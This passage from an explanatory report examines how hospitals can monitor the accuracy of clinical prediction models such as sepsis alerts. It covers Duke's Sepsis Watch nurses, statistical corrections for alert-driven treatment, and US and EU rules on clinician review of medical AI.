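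Ansari and colleagues propose estimating how many events the alerts prevented and adding them back. In the example, the alerts prevented 21 collapses, so true PPV is (21 + 21) / 135, or 31%, and true sensitivity is 1 − 28 / (49 + 21), or 60%. Because nobody can observe a collapse that didn't happen, they estimate the number prevented from how much the treatment lowers a patient's risk and how many more patients receive it. Suppose the treatment lowers risk by 20 percentage points on average. If staff gave it to 60 patients in 1,000 before the alerts and 165 after, it prevented 12 collapses before and 33 after, a difference of 21.

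In their simulations, Ansari and colleagues raised the share of patients treated by up to 16 percentage points. At that level, the uncorrected sensitivity was about 40% too low and the uncorrected PPV about 65% too low, while the corrected estimates stayed close to the truth. The simulations favoured the method because the researchers knew how the outcomes were generated. In a real hospital, doctors tend to treat the sickest patients, which can make a good treatment look useless unless the analyst accounts for everything that influenced the doctors' decisions. The method also assumes one prediction per patient, but Epic's sepsis model makes a new one every 15 minutes.

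The simpler remedies have drawbacks too. A hospital could get a clear measure of the model's accuracy by hiding the alerts for some patients at random, but those patients would lose a possibly useful warning. It could track death rates instead, but these also change with the season and with other improvements in care. Or it could study only the patients whom staff left untreated. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) warns that this can produce more false alarms about the model, because the mix of untreated patients changes as clinicians come to trust the model.

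Ansari and colleagues show that treatment prompted by alerts does not affect the share of unflagged patients who collapse, which stays at 28 in 865 in the example. A hospital could therefore monitor that share and investigate if it rises. But this works only if the absence of an alert doesn't change anyone's behaviour, and some mammogram readers did take the absence of a mark as a reason not to recall a woman.

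The opposite error is more dangerous, since a harmful model can look accurate. Suppose doctors withhold treatment from certain patients because a model predicts they will die even if treated. The patients die and the prediction appears correct, even if treatment would have saved some of them. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* concludes that a drop in AUROC after a model goes live can be a good sign, and that a steady AUROC can hide harm. It suggests that results like Michigan's might deserve a second look for this reason, but the effect can't explain Michigan's low AUROC because the researchers excluded hospitalizations in which staff could have received the alerts.

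Sepsis alerts can also inflate a model's apparent accuracy by prompting clinicians to place the orders that are later used to identify sepsis cases, so a hospital can't assume that the error always goes in one direction. The scoping review *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* found that hospitals still need specific guidance on how to monitor these systems.

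### Duke's nurses and Sepsis Watch

Duke University Hospital in North Carolina made reviewing sepsis alerts part of the job of its rapid response nurses, who help with deteriorating patients throughout the building. The alerts came from Sepsis Watch, a new system that went live in the emergency department in November 2018. Earlier alerts at the hospital had tired out the staff without improving outcomes.

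*Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, 2020) describes a system in which a deep learning model recalculated each patient's risk of sepsis every hour, and a separate program checked every five minutes for patients who already met the criteria for it. A nurse saw the results on a tablet or phone and called the emergency doctor about every patient who met the criteria or was at high risk. Patients went on the treatment list only after the doctor had independently confirmed the diagnosis. The nurse then checked that staff completed the recommended care at three and six hours.

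This arrangement had several things that a ward usually lacks. A small group of nurses saw the alerts for the whole department, so they could learn how the model behaved much faster than a bedside nurse who gets a few alerts a week. Each call also led to a decision by a doctor. The hospital had run the model silently before launch. It had also built one web page to monitor the link to its records and another to show daily and weekly counts and averages of the model's inputs and scores. During the six-month pilot, the system was available 99.34% of the time, which implies about 29 hours of interruptions. In one incident the data stopped updating, which a doctor could easily mistake for a quiet shift.

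The nurses also influenced the design. The first version let them hide a patient for 12 hours, but the second kept every patient visible.

The calls were harder than the workflow diagram suggested. In *Repairing Innovation* (2020), a study of how Sepsis Watch fitted into the hospital, Elish and Watkins found that nurses did a great deal of unrecognised work to make it acceptable. The nurses had to tell doctors, who ranked above them, that a computer had flagged one of the doctors' patients for possible sepsis, and they chose their words and timing carefully. In Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair*, a discussion of the study, the participants described how nurses used what they knew of the team's schedules.

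Some doctors were indifferent to the nurses' calls or suspicious of them. *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It* reports that when doctors asked why the software had flagged a patient, Dina Sarro, one of the nurses, could not give a good answer "because it's based on an algorithm". Duke's clinical leaders had knowingly accepted this problem because they cared most about positive predictive value and were willing to use a model that was hard to explain if it performed better.

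Elish and Watkins's findings suggest that relying on such nurses to detect a failing model is risky, because a nurse who is good at persuading doctors to accept alerts can keep a poor model in use too long. Duke reduced this risk by measuring the model separately, but a hospital that copied only the nurses' phone calls would not. The accounts of Sepsis Watch show that nurses and doctors can share the work of review, and that this takes training and time. They don't show how many faults the nurses found or whether fewer patients died. Sendak also belonged to the team that built the system.

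### What the law expects of the clinician

American law exempts some medical software from regulation partly because a professional can check it. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that advises professionals is not a medical device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work with medical information such as a patient's records, and it must support a professional's decision without replacing it. The professional must also be able to independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

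In guidance issued in 2022, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interpreted the exemption narrowly. It treated software as a device if it detects a life-threatening condition such as sepsis and alerts staff, and warned that people under time pressure are more likely to accept a computer's suggestion. The agency relaxed parts of the guidance in January 2026. For example, it said it did not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, if the software meets the other conditions. To be exempt, software must still let the professional review the basis for its recommendations, because the statute requires it.

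In practice, Sepsis Watch fit that condition only loosely. Sendak reports that Duke worked with regulatory officials to ensure that the system, which launched before the 2022 guidance, qualified as decision support and not as a diagnostic device. Doctors could examine the patient and reach their own diagnosis, but the nurse who called them could not tell them what the score was based on.

Clinicians may learn little about a model's accuracy even when they can see how it makes its predictions. Customers could see the formula for Epic's first sepsis model, according to Epic, but they couldn't tell from it how many patients the model would miss.

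From January 2025, another US rule required developers of certified health records to give users, but not the public, information about the predictive tools they supplied, including each tool's purpose, training data and performance in tests. In December 2025, the federal health technology office that made the rule proposed removing these requirements, often called model cards, as part of a wider cut in regulation. The information would mainly have helped committees choosing or testing a model, since a nurse treating a patient has no time to read it. The video meeting that Wong and colleagues cite for Epic's own accuracy figures took place in February 2025, a month after the rule took effect.

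The European Union's AI Act requires more of makers and hospitals. Makers of high-risk systems must design them so that a person can understand their limits, notice malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, override the output and stop the system. Hospitals must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These conditions are sensible, but awareness alone gives little protection. The doctors in the Pakistan trial had trained in criticising AI output and still did worse when its advice was wrong.

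Those duties do not yet apply. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved the dates for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The 2027 date applies to uses the Act itself lists, including the triage of emergency patients. AI in products that other European safety laws already cover, such as medical devices, has until the 2028 date.

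The EU AI Act also requires makers to monitor their systems after sale. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) proposes that this monitoring include missed diagnoses, late diagnoses and how often doctors override the software, and that purchase contracts specify whether the maker or the hospital does each part. The override records would then be useful evidence, provided somebody also checks which overrides were right.

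### Whether the law should rely on the reviewer

The best argument for relying on clinicians is that no regulator can approve a model once for every hospital. Epic's second sepsis model needed very different thresholds at different hospitals, and patients and routines keep changing after approval. A clinician is present for every decision and may know something missing from the record. In the London simulation, doctors stopped most of the extreme doses without a regulator's help. Stricter rules would also cost money, which might discourage a hospital from building a tool like Sepsis Watch for its own patients.

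But while these arguments support having a clinician make the decision about each patient, they don't support treating that decision as a test of the software. A doctor who stops a bad dose protects one patient, but the software's maker may never hear about it, and there is no record when a doctor misses an error that looks plausible. The American exemption requires that the professional be able to review the basis of a recommendation, and a maker can meet that condition even if no professional has time to do the review.

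Relying on the reviewer also puts responsibility on the person with the least information. The maker knows how it trained the model, and the hospital has the scores and outcomes of thousands of patients, while the nurse has only the alert and the patient. If an alert turns out to be wrong, it is easy to blame her for not using her judgment, though she could hardly have known the model's sensitivity.

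A law requiring hospitals to test their models would assign the work to the institutions that hold most of the data. That would be reasonable for a hospital the size of Michigan's, but the law would have to let a hospital that admits five patients a day pool its results with similar hospitals, or require the vendor to pay for the test.
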